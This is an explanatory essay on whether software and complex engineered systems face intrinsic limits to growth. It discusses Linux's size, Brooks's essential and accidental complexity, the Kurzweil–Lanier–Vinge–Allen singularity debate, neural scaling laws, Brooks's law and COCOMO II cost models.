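# Whether complex engineered systems and software have intrinsic limits to their growth

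## What counts as a limit on an engineered system

Machines and programs have grown steadily larger and more complex, and engineers have argued for nearly sixty years about whether something inherent in complex systems must eventually stop this growth. The question also matters outside engineering, because forecasts of rapid technological progress usually assume that capability can keep growing. In much of the argument, people misunderstand each other because they use the word "limit" for several different things.

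Linux is a convenient example. It is an operating-system kernel, the program that sits between a computer's hardware and the other software running on it. It had about 10,000 lines of code when Linus Torvalds announced it in 1991, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux was announced by Linus Torvalds 35 years ago today* puts it at 40 million in August 2026. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) gives 41.6 million that November, but ilsoftware.it's *Linux 7.2 supera 43 milioni di righe* reports 43.9 million for an earlier version. Because these counts conflict, "over forty million" is about as precise as one can safely be. Linux has therefore doubled in size twelve times in thirty-five years, or about once every three years.

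A thirteenth doubling might not happen if the developers no longer understand enough of the program to change it safely, or if each change breaks so much else that repairs take up all the available time. The companies that pay for the work might also run out of money or no longer have a reason to fund it. Or perhaps nothing will prevent another doubling, and doublings will just become less frequent.

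Engineers first asked this sort of question about software at a NATO Science Committee conference in Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968. In the conference report, *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), one delegate relayed the IBM chief's figures for OS/360, the company's new operating system, which cost over $50 million a year during its preparation and took at least 5,000 man-years of work. Some of those present spoke of a "software crisis", and the name stuck. Others objected that payroll programs and sorting routines were not in crisis, and that the trouble lay with large systems. Hellige (2006) thinks the description of the crisis was greatly exaggerated, and points out that it was presented together with proposed cures. The concern had some basis, however, as Randell, looking back in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, found that some large one-off projects still had troubles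 much like those of 1968.

### Ceilings, diminishing returns and slowdowns

Someone who says that software "can't keep growing like this" could be making any of three claims. A ceiling is a level of size or capability that a system cannot pass, however much effort goes into it. Diminishing returns means that each gain takes more effort than the last, though there is no level at which gains stop. A slowdown, which is a weaker claim than either, means that growth continues at a lower rate than before, even if the effort per gain has not risen.

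For example, suppose a system has 10 units of capability, and each doubling of effort so far has tripled its capability. Its builders then double their effort five more times.

| Total effort | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues (each doubling triples capability) | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 | 810 | 2,430 |
| Slowdown (each doubling doubles capability) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
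| Diminishing returns (each doubling adds 10) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ceiling at 30 (each doubling closes half the remaining gap) | 10 | 20 | 25 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 29.4 |

After one doubling, the slowdown, the diminishing returns and the ceiling all give 20. An observer with only the first disappointing result cannot tell which one caused it, and later results distinguish them only slowly if the measurements are noisy.

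With diminishing returns, the first 10 extra units of capability take one unit of effort and the last 10 take 16. How much this matters depends on how much effort is available. If the builders can double their effort every year, capability rises by 10 units a year for as long as they do. If they can never exceed 32 units of effort, capability stops at 60, and an outsider could not tell this from a ceiling. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves proposed a "complexity brake", in which progress slows as a subject requires ever more specialised knowledge. This is a claim about diminishing returns and does not by itself imply a ceiling.

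Linux's growth has slowed, at least in percentage terms. SoylentNews gives a count of 39.9 million lines for version 7.1, so the total rose by about 4 per cent over the three release cycles to 7.4, or roughly half a year. Doubling every three years would have meant a rise of about 12 per cent. Yet the 7.4 cycle opened with 19,671 changes, the most on record. A project can receive more changes than ever while its growth rate falls, because the same number of new lines is a smaller share of a larger total.

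### Exponential and logistic growth

Exponential growth follows the formula N(t) = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the starting size, r the growth rate and t the time. The quantity doubles at a fixed interval of about 0.69/r. Logistic growth, also called an S-curve, has a ceiling K built into it:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) · e^(−rt))

A logistic quantity N grows at the rate rN(1 − N/K). While N is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Absolute growth is fastest when N reaches half of K, and after that the curve flattens.

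Suppose both curves start at 1, the exponential one doubles every year, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years, the exponential curve is at 32 and the logistic one is at 31. They are at 1,024 and 506 after ten years, and at 32,768 and 970 after fifteen. A long record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling. A falling growth rate is also weak evidence for one, since slowdowns and diminishing returns have the same effect.

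The best-known record of exponential growth in engineering is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, usually given as about two years. It describes what the chip industry achieved, and no principle of physics requires it to continue.

### Limits in principle and limits in practice

A conceptual limit holds in principle. The model case is Claude Shannon's theorem that a channel of bandwidth B, with signal power S and noise power N, can reliably carry at most B · log₂(1 + S/N) bits per second. A telephone line 3,000 hertz wide, with a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise, can therefore carry at most about 30,000 bits per second, no matter who builds the equipment. At Garmisch, the American engineer E. E. David wished for an equivalent for software. In a paper that Naur and Randell reproduce, he said there was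 no theory for calculating limits on a program's size, performance or complexity. Computer science does have undecidability theorems, which show that no program can answer certain questions for every case, but they don't set a maximum size for programs.

A practical limit comes from cost, time, skill or reliability, and better methods may move it. Another delegate, Alex d'Agapeyeff, reported that in large on-line systems testing a change cost almost a hundred times as much as making it, so nobody could afford to test changes often. That ratio was not mathematically necessary, and cheaper testing would have lowered it.

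There is a separate distinction between intrinsic and contingent limits. An intrinsic limit follows from the nature of the system or of computation, while a contingent one follows from present tools, budgets or organisations. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, supplies examples of both. In the days of batch processing, programmers handed in a program, waited for the result, and meanwhile forgot the details of what they had been doing. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, treats this as an accident of the tools, and time-sharing computers, which responded while the programmer sat at the terminal, largely cured it. (The cure had its own ceiling. Once the response time drops below about a tenth of a second people stop noticing it, and making it shorter gains nothing.)

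Brooks's candidate for an intrinsic limit is the variety of elements in software. A larger building repeats many of the same elements, but programmers merge similar pieces of code into one, so a larger program has to contain a greater number of different elements. Brooks argues that in most cases these elements interact in ways that make complexity grow much faster than size. If he is right, the limit is intrinsic but also practical, because it makes growth harder but not impossible. How much harder depends partly on modularity, which means building a system from parts that affect one another only through a few fixed connections.

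A limit that comes from current methods can easily be mistaken for an intrinsic one. At Garmisch in 1968, the British computer scientist John Buxton said that the good systems in use came from small groups, and that putting more than twenty programmers on a project was usually disastrous. Alan Perlis replied that the field would die unless it learned to build with hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Buxton may well have been right about projects at the time, but thousands of developers now contribute to Linux, according to ilsoftware.it, so the limit of twenty came from the methods used then.

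Practical limits can also stop builders well short of a ceiling. De Weck (2016), in *When is complex too complex?*, models a product whose performance P rises with its complexity C and then saturates, while its development cost keeps climbing:

P = P_max · kCⁿ / (1 + kCⁿ), and cost = aCᵐ

Here P_max is the ceiling on performance, n governs how fast performance improves, m governs how fast cost rises, and k and a are constants. The best value for money, meaning the highest ratio of performance to cost, is at P = P_max(1 − m/n), provided that n is larger than m. De Weck's experiments, in which volunteers assembled model molecules, suggested that m is about 1.5. If n is 3, a value chosen only for illustration, a sensible firm stops at half of P_max because cost would then rise proportionally faster than performance, rather than because it has reached the ceiling.

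### Size and capability

So far "growth" has meant an increase in either size or capability, and one can increase without the other. Size is the number of lines of code or parts, and capability is what the system can do, how well, and how reliably.

About a quarter of the 41.6 million lines in Slashdot's count are comments or blanks. Of the 39.9 million lines in version 7.1, more than 6 million belong to the drivers for AMD's graphics chips, including automatically generated header files for each chip. According to ilsoftware.it, a substantial part of this code consists of hardware definitions and tables with no complicated logic. The chips would not work without these drivers, but nobody would say that the drivers account for 15 per cent of what Linux can do or of what makes it hard to understand.

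A system can also become more capable while its code shrinks. Garmisch delegate A. G. Fraser described a system that kept gaining special-purpose additions because its basic design was inadequate in one area. When his team replaced that section of the core, the apparent need for the additions disappeared and the product improved considerably.

A limit on size therefore matters little by itself, since a machine could lengthen a program by generating tables until storage ran out. The more important question is whether capability has a limit, but capability is harder to measure than size, so people quote line counts because they are available.

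### Why complexity has no single measure

*Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) reports that software complexity has no agreed definition despite decades of research. This is partly because difficulty depends on who or what faces it. A computer needs time and memory to run a program, a user has to learn to operate it, a developer has to understand its structure before changing it, and an organisation has to coordinate the developers. A program can be hard in one of these respects and easy in another. For questions about growth, the most useful sense of complexity is the number of parts in a system, together with the interactions among them that someone must understand to predict or change it.

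Even in that sense, counting parts gives a different answer from counting interactions. De Weck divides the Wright brothers' aeroplane into 18 parts, including the pilot, and finds 86 connections among them, of which 62 are physical and 24 carry material, energy or information. Systems can also differ in complexity when both counts are the same. Three of his model molecules each have 12 pieces and 22 connections, but his formula scores them at 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0 because the connections form different patterns. The formula is C = C₁ + C₂C₃, where C₁ is the total complexity of the parts, C₂ is the total complexity of the connections, and C₃ depends on the pattern of connections.

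Other researchers have proposed dozens of other measures, but the more elaborate ones are not always better. Mens describes work by Kitchenham, who found that simple counts of lines and branches identified modules prone to faults and frequent change better than a formula based on the flow of information between modules. Size is therefore a fair first indicator, although two programs of the same length can differ a great deal in complexity. Nobody can say that one system is exactly three times as complex as another and expect everyone to agree, and any claim that complexity has reached a critical level is open to the same dispute.

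### Essential and accidental complexity

Brooks instead classifies difficulty by its source. Essential complexity comes from the problem. A payroll program has to apply the tax rules, and no programming language can reduce the number of rules. Accidental complexity comes from the tools. A programmer writing the same program in machine code also has to think about registers and memory addresses, which are unrelated to payroll.

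The distinction matters because removing accidental difficulties can raise productivity only as far as their share of the effort allows. If they take up a fraction *f* of the effort, removing all of them multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *f*). With *f* at one half, perfect tools double productivity. A tenfold gain needs *f* to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that so much accidental work was left in 1986. High-level languages had already removed a great deal of it, which he estimated had raised productivity by a factor of five or more.

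"No Silver Bullet" makes a claim about how fast software can improve, though it is often read as setting a ceiling. Brooks predicted that no *single* development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade, but he also said that steady work on many fronts should bring one. He did not expect software to match the pace of Moore's law, and he considered hardware the anomaly, with a millionfold gain in price-performance in thirty years.

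Essential complexity can also change when requirements change. Brooks classes the arbitrary rules and interfaces that a program must conform to as essential because redesigning the program alone cannot remove them. But people can change them, as his account of payroll software shows. In 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer would pay another $250,000 for a payroll program tailored to the firm's procedures. By the 1980s the buyer of a $50,000 machine could not afford that, so firms bought a standard package and changed their procedures to suit it. De Weck's proposed "First Law of Systems Engineering" is that, for a fixed set of requirements, a system's total complexity cannot fall below a certain minimum. The payroll customers got below the old minimum by simplifying their requirements.

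## The dispute over software between Lanier, Vinge, Allen and Kurzweil

By 2000 the gap between hardware and software that Brooks had described mattered to forecasters as well as engineers. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on speech recognition, was predicting that machines would reach human-level intelligence and then bring about a "singularity", a time when non-biological intelligence dominates biological intelligence. He relied heavily on the exponential growth of computing power, though he accepted that hardware was not enough. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain by 2020 and the software to take until about 2030. His critics doubted, for different reasons, that the software would arrive on any such schedule.

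### Lanier's slow laptop

In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published on the website Edge in 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and more bloated as processors become faster, until they have used up the gain in speed. He admitted that this was not entirely fair, since speech recognition, translation and databases had all improved.

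His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 the indexing took about an hour. Ten years later, on a laptop that was faster and larger in every respect, it ran overnight.

Part of the explanation is that many algorithms take more than twice as long to process twice as much data. Suppose a computer's store of data grows from a million items to a billion, while its processor becomes a thousand times faster. A job that used to take an hour still takes an hour if its running time is proportional to the number of items, n. If the time is proportional to n log n, as it is for good sorting methods, the job takes an hour and a half. If the time is proportional to n², it takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

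Lanier also blamed what he called "messy" scaling, in which one part of a system grows faster than another and creates a bottleneck. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read them. If capacity grows a hundredfold and reading speed only tenfold, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long, however fast the processor is, which is enough by itself to turn a one-hour job into an overnight one. Building an index takes little more than linear time, so the disk probably contributed more to Lanier's overnight delay than the algorithm did.

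His other causes concern the way people write software. Programs are brittle because a small fault can stop the whole program, where a physical structure would only bend. As a program grows, more of it consists of legacy code, old code that newer parts still have to work with. Programmers also spend more of their time on subtle incompatibilities between pieces written for different purposes. Planning for future programmers is expensive, so people under time pressure take shortcuts that make the brittleness worse. Lanier thought some of these failings might appear even if non-human agents wrote the code.

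Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, blamed the delays on users, who keep asking for more. He said faster processors would soon eliminate the waiting if users were willing to freeze what their software does, and he suggested that anyone who thought old software was better try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. This fairly answers the complaint about speed, because the new laptop was indexing far more material than the old one. Later search programs also avoided most of the overnight run by re-indexing only the files that had changed. The delays Lanier described were real, but in this case they reflected a practical limit that a better method could ease.

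Kurzweil answered the charge that software is brittle by pointing to the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care. He said he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. These examples are evidence that complex programs can be reliable, but Lanier had complained that it is hard to make software reliable and modifiable at the same time. The makers of landing systems spend heavily on checking them and change them slowly, so the examples don't show that reliable software can also be easy to modify.

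### How fast software was improving

Kurzweil also claimed that software was improving exponentially. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled roughly every year. He seems to have based the software estimate on his own experience that teams of three or four people were achieving in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, the effort fell from 144 person-months to about ten, so productivity doubled about every six and a half years.

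One inventor's recollection of his own teams is weak evidence for an industry-wide rate. If the rate is right, though, hardware improves about a billionfold over thirty years while software productivity improves 32-fold. Software productivity would then take twenty years to reach the tenfold improvement that Brooks expected from steady work on many fronts. On this point Kurzweil's view was fairly close to that of the engineers who worried about software, since he conceded that software lagged behind hardware and denied only that this would prevent human-level AI.

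Kurzweil's best-known example is speech recognition software. In 1985 a package cost $5,000, recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001 a $50 package recognized 100,000 words, handled continuous speech, needed five minutes of training and was much more accurate.

Vocabulary per dollar, a crude measure, grew ten-thousandfold in sixteen years, doubling every 1.2 years. Kurzweil's six-year doubling of programmers' productivity would have given only about a sixfold gain, so most of the improvement must have come from something else. Faster processors could search a larger vocabulary in the time available, and a product with many buyers can be cheap because they share the cost of developing it. The example shows that users got far better software for less money, but it is poor evidence about how hard the software was to write, which was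 Lanier's complaint.

### The law of accelerating returns

Behind these figures was a general theory. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology feeds on itself, because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He gave a simple model for computing. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

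V = C₁W, and dW/dt = C₂V

Together these give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially, and V grows with it. Kurzweil then assumed that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. He compared the model with data on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

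The record for hardware is impressive, but the model's exponential growth depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing power always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much engineers already know. If new knowledge became harder to find, so that dW/dt were proportional to the square root of W, then W would grow only with the square of time. Kurzweil had data on 49 machines to support his assumption for hardware, but only the six-year estimate for software.

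Kurzweil also used the theory to answer the objection that exponential growth always runs out. He agreed that each technology, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, and counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. He argued that as one paradigm approached its limit, pressure grew on researchers to find another, and that the successive S-curves added up to an exponential.

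Successive S-curves add up to an exponential only under certain conditions. If a new paradigm arrives every ten years, and each has a ceiling about a thousand times higher than the last, the combined curve doubles about once a year. Growth plateaus if the next paradigm arrives late, and stops being exponential if the new ceiling is only twice as high. Pressure to find a successor makes one more likely, but a suitable one may not exist.

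Transport is the usual counterexample to the law of accelerating returns. One critic quoted in *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* finds it hard to reconcile such a law with four decades of no meaningful progress in transport technology. Kurzweil had already told Lanier that transport was at the top of its S-curve because communications now met many of the needs that travel used to meet. That may be true, but if any stalled technology, including software, can be excused as one that people no longer need to improve, the law becomes very hard to test.

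### Self-organising methods and the genome

Kurzweil's most important reply to Lanier was that intelligent software need not be brittle, because programmers need not write all of it. He worked with self-organising methods such as neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units that adjust their connections in response to examples. He said that these methods, if set up in the right way, could produce subtle behaviour that their designers had not predicted. They offered a way to make a system more complex without adding explicit rules that could break, though he did not call them an easy short cut.

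Kurzweil supported this with an argument from the human genome, which contains about 800 million bytes. He estimated that removing the repeated sequences leaves only 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and he thought that describing them would take about a million times as much information as the genome holds. He concluded that the genome must specify processes that build the brain, with a good deal of randomness in the wiring, and that experience must supply much of the rest. A machine could likewise become intelligent from a fairly small initial design.

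Kurzweil's figures vary (*The Law of Accelerating Returns* gives 100 million bytes for the brain's design), but a factor of four hardly affects the argument. A more serious problem is that even a short design can take a long time to find, and evolution needed billions of years to produce this one. The genome also works only inside a living cell, which has the machinery to carry out its instructions, so the byte count leaves out part of what is needed to make a brain. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports that Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers disagreed about what the genome's size implies but agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer the brain by examining the genome. The argument therefore shows at most that intelligence does not require an enormous hand-written program, and leaves open whether anyone will soon find the small one.

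Kurzweil also used the brain to answer Lanier's point about algorithms whose computing needs grow faster than the size of the problem. The brain's connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet people recognise faces and understand speech in real time. Methods that scale well enough for human intelligence must therefore exist. This is a good reply for abilities up to the human level, but it leaves open how quickly the computation required grows above that level.

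In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam assumed for that further stretch, by analogy with other hard problems, that the work of designing an intelligence rises with the square of how intelligent it is. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.4. The next gain would be 19 per cent, and all the gains together would no more than double the first AI's intelligence. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on the square law, which Naam supports only by analogy.

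### Vinge's logarithmic relation

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea of the singularity before Kurzweil took it up. In a talk about possible paths to the singularity, Vinge (2005) briefly considered that it might not happen, although he expected it to. He suggested that Murphy's law might defeat Moore's law, with the maximum effectiveness of a software system increasing only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware (its speed, bandwidth and memory).

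In symbols, let S be the greatest possible effectiveness of software, H the power of the hardware, and k a constant:

S = k log H

If hardware doubles every T years from a starting level H₀, then H = H₀ · 2^(t/T), and so

S = k log H₀ + (k log 2 / T) · t

The first term is fixed and the second grows linearly, so exponential growth in hardware gives linear progress in software. Each doubling of hardware adds the same amount, which means that returns diminish but have no ceiling. Doubling S requires squaring H, so a system that needed a million units of hardware power would need a trillion to become twice as effective.

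Under Vinge's relation, software improves in a straight line only if hardware doubles at a constant interval, and Kurzweil believed that the interval was shrinking. If it fell from three years to one, as it did in his figures for the twentieth century, software would improve three times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. If the growth rate of hardware rose exponentially, as his fuller model implies, the logarithm of hardware power would also grow exponentially, and so would software. Vinge's relation therefore rules out Kurzweil's conclusion only if hardware grows no faster than an ordinary exponential.

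Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to "do the software". Ambitious projects to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, and their owners have to abandon some of them, however much they have spent. Attempts at full automation produce a new kind of disaster. Human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, he said, but a bug in a fully automatic system might send a dozen to the same place at the same time.

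Customers then see no reason to buy faster computers that they cannot use properly, and manufacturers slow down their improvements. Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Basic research in materials science also stagnates, partly because it lacks new computers. Simple and regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stop improving, so people end up with excellent entertainment and very large databases that no software can exploit.

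Vinge presented this as a scenario that a careful planner should consider, not as a forecast. In both talks he still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. By late 2026, demand for hardware had not followed his scenario. Large projects still fail, but companies want more advanced chips than manufacturers can easily supply, mainly because they have found software that can use them.

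### Vinge's relation and neural scaling laws

That software consists largely of neural networks, and researchers have measured how it improves with computing power. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here L is the error, called the loss, and C is the amount of computing. Ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. Such regularities are called neural scaling laws, and the returns on computing they describe diminish almost as steeply as Vinge had supposed.

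The table compares the two relations for hardware that doubles every year. For the scaling law, effectiveness here means the inverse of the error. Both rows start at 10, and the first doubling adds about 0.35 to each.

| Years | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware power (approximate) | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Vinge's logarithmic relation | 10 | 13.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Power law with exponent 0.05 | 10 | 14.1 | 20.0 | 28.3 |

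The rows would be hard to tell apart after ten years, but in the long run they differ a good deal, because the logarithmic relation gives a straight line and the power law gives an exponential that doubles every twenty years. The choice of measure matters even more. If effectiveness means the negative logarithm of the error, the scaling law is exactly Vinge's relation.

Neither measure is the same as usefulness. Suppose an AI system carries out a task in many steps, each step has the same probability of success, and one mistake ruins the task. With 99 per cent reliability per step, the system has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and with 99.9 per cent reliability, one of 693 steps. Each halving of a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task the system can manage, so task length can grow rapidly even when errors fall slowly. Real systems can sometimes notice and correct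 their mistakes, so this calculation is too simple, but it shows that Vinge's relation has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure effectiveness.

Scaling laws also cannot establish the upper bound that Vinge proposed, which applied to the best software anyone could write. Each law describes one family of methods, trained in one way, and a better method can achieve the same error with less computing. The measurements support his general intuition that software can need very large increases in hardware for modest gains, but they give little support to his conclusion that the gains would be too small for anyone to want the hardware.

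### Allen and Greaves on understanding the brain

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*, disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. Somebody would have to write much more capable software, which would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" that researchers had barely begun to acquire. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long passages from the essay and from Kurzweil's reply.

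In *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, AI Impacts summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument that human-level AI needs suitable software as well as hardware. They argued that to get this software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves expected the complexity brake to slow brain science, because scientists who study a natural system more deeply have to keep extending their theories in more complicated ways. They contrast the brain with a computer in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in his blog post *The Complexity Brake*. A computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution and the environment have individually refined every circuit in the brain. Researchers find more variation in the brain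 the more closely they look.

Allen and Greaves argue that duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight without knowing how its parts work together. They also argue that no one can count on discovery getting steadily faster. In extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe science as slow laboratory work with unpredictable flashes of insight, which sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled.

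This is a plausible description of much of science, and Kling thought it applied to cancer and macroeconomics too. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody had known was there. Both have a point, since a good theory can make old questions easy while raising harder ones. The brake is therefore a tendency whose strength has to be measured, which Allen and Greaves did not do. AI Impacts similarly complains that without comparable measures of progress, nobody can tell whether progress is too slow to reach a given goal by a given year.

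In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil complains that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which he wrote to answer earlier criticisms, including the charge that "software is stuck in the mud". His main replies are in the longer passages of *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*.

Allen and Greaves had said that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and would work until it didn't. Kurzweil compared it with thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one gas particle but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He said individual technology projects were just as unpredictable and the overall trend just as regular. The comparison is weak. A gas contains an enormous number of particles, and physicists have well-tested theories of how they behave. Technology projects are far fewer, they copy one another and compete for the same money,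 and nobody has a comparable theory of them. As Allen and Greaves had said, the regularity of the trend is an observation about the past.

Kurzweil's argument about the brain's complexity was stronger. If every circuit had a unique design, specifying them all would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, but the genome holds only tens of millions after compression. The brain must therefore contain massive repetition. Kurzweil pointed to about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms in the cortex and to billions of repeated patterns of neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The blog that reproduces his reply warns against judging the rest of the brain by the cerebellum. Experience also shapes the circuits, so a repetitive design can still produce an adult brain with a great deal of variation. Kurzweil could accept this, because he expected AI systems to learn from experience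 too.

His most telling reply, made almost as an aside, was that although he wanted to learn from the brain to speed up AI research, much of that research had already progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, attacked the same premise more directly, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, but the argument applies more generally.

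### Ability without a theory of cognition

Events since 2011 have gone against the premise that a theory of cognition had to come first. Large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, can translate, answer questions, write programs and solve difficult mathematical problems. Their builders had no detailed scientific account of how people do these things. They took a loose idea from biology, many simple units with adjustable connections, and combined it with a great deal of text and computing power. Creating something from scratch in this way, one of the three routes in AI Impacts' reconstruction, has gone much further than Allen and Greaves thought likely.

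The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience accurately, but engineers found a way to make progress without waiting for neuroscience to finish. "The Singularity Isn't Near" was about 2045 and a transformation much larger than the arrival of capable AI systems, so the results do not refute its title. But the claim that nobody knows how the mind works no longer supports Allen and Greaves's date.

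Kurzweil's own favoured route has not fared much better. He called reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling way to obtain the software of intelligence, and in 2001 he thought it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. The systems that succeeded did not depend on such models. His essay on accelerating returns also suggested that researchers might train neural nets, combined with other methods, to understand language. Computers would be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century, and could then read all of the world's literature. That was very close to how language models acquired their abilities. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* identifies the rate at which people gain the understanding needed for software as a key disagreement between Kurzweil and other commentators, including Allen. The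 software needed less of that understanding than either Kurzweil or Allen had assumed.

Neural networks do not necessarily remove the old difficulties of conventional software. Programmers write a payroll system rule by rule because it has to apply each rule exactly, and they need to find and change the relevant lines when a rule changes. A neural network has no such lines because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and further training to correct one fault can alter its behaviour elsewhere. Networks usually tolerate a misspelt word or a noisy picture much better than a hand-written rule would, which supports Kurzweil's claim that they are less brittle. But they can also fail on inputs that look almost the same as ones they handle well, and their builders often cannot explain why. To predict or repair those failures, builders need the kind of detailed understanding that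 training allowed them to skip, so a version of the complexity brake may apply to the networks themselves.

Neural networks also run on conventional software. The code that defines a language model can be short, much as Kurzweil's argument from the genome would suggest, but it depends on numerical libraries, drivers and operating systems that people have been extending for decades. These include the millions of lines in Linux that support AMD's graphics chips, a family of chips that also runs neural networks. When a new chip arrives, programmers still have to make the old code work with it.

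## Interactions among parts, and how modular design contains them

Much of the work of adapting old code to a new chip lies in the connections between parts. The oldest argument that complexity must stop growth is based on such connections. A system of n parts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If every pair needs even a little attention, handling the pairs must eventually take more work than everything else. The argument depends on how many pairs interact, which designers can partly control.

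### Communication among programmers

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks applied this count to the people on a project. Each new worker needs training in the technology, the goals and the plan, so the total training effort rises in proportion to the number of workers. If each part of the task needs separate coordination with every other part, every pair of workers must also communicate. Three workers form three pairs, ten form 45, and a hundred form 4,950.

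Brooks's law follows from this reasoning: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Programmers usually explain that the benefit of having more programmers is proportional to their number, while the effort of coordinating them is proportional to the square of that number, as in the entry *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's article *Brooks's law*. The law applies only to late projects, in which newcomers take up the time of people who are already behind.

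Suppose that each communication path between two people takes 1 per cent of each person's working time. In a team of n people, everyone spends n − 1 per cent of the time communicating, so the team does the work of n(1 − (n − 1)/100) uninterrupted people. On these assumptions, output has a ceiling of about 25 people's work, reached with a team of fifty. A team of a hundred does the work of one person, because everyone spends 99 per cent of the time communicating.

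The hundred people could instead form ten teams of ten, with one contact in each team who talks to the other nine contacts. Each team has 45 internal paths and the contacts have another 45 among themselves, for a total of 495. Ordinary members spend 9 per cent of their time communicating and contacts spend 18 per cent, so the hundred people do the work of about ninety. This works only if the contacts can pass on everything the other teams need to know. If the project is badly divided, they can't, and people start talking directly to members of other teams.

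### What larger programs cost

Records of actual projects give a rough test of how quickly costs outrun size. COCOMO II, short for Constructive Cost Model, is a widely used set of formulas for estimating software effort. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives effort in person-months as

effort = 2.94 × (size)^E × M

where size is in thousands of lines of code and M is a product of adjustments that equals 1 for an average project. The exponent E is 0.91 plus a hundredth of the sum of five "scale factors". These rate how familiar the product is, how rigid its requirements are, how thoroughly the developers settle the architecture and the main risks early on, how well the people involved cooperate, and how mature the organisation's methods are. The Center fitted the constants to data from 161 projects.

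When all five factors have the middle rating, they add up to 18.97 and E is about 1.10. The table shows what this and other exponents imply for a program a thousand times larger.

| Project | Exponent | Effort | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rating on all five factors | 0.91 | 540 times | Falls by nearly half |
| Middle rating on all five | 1.10 | 2,000 times | Doubles |
| Worst rating on all five | 1.23 | 4,800 times | Rises nearly fivefold |
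| Effort proportional to the square of size | 2 | 1,000,000 times | Rises a thousandfold |

Typically, then, larger programs cost more per line, but a thousandfold increase in size only about doubles that cost. These diminishing returns are mild compared with the growth in the number of pairs of parts, and the formula includes no upper limit on size.

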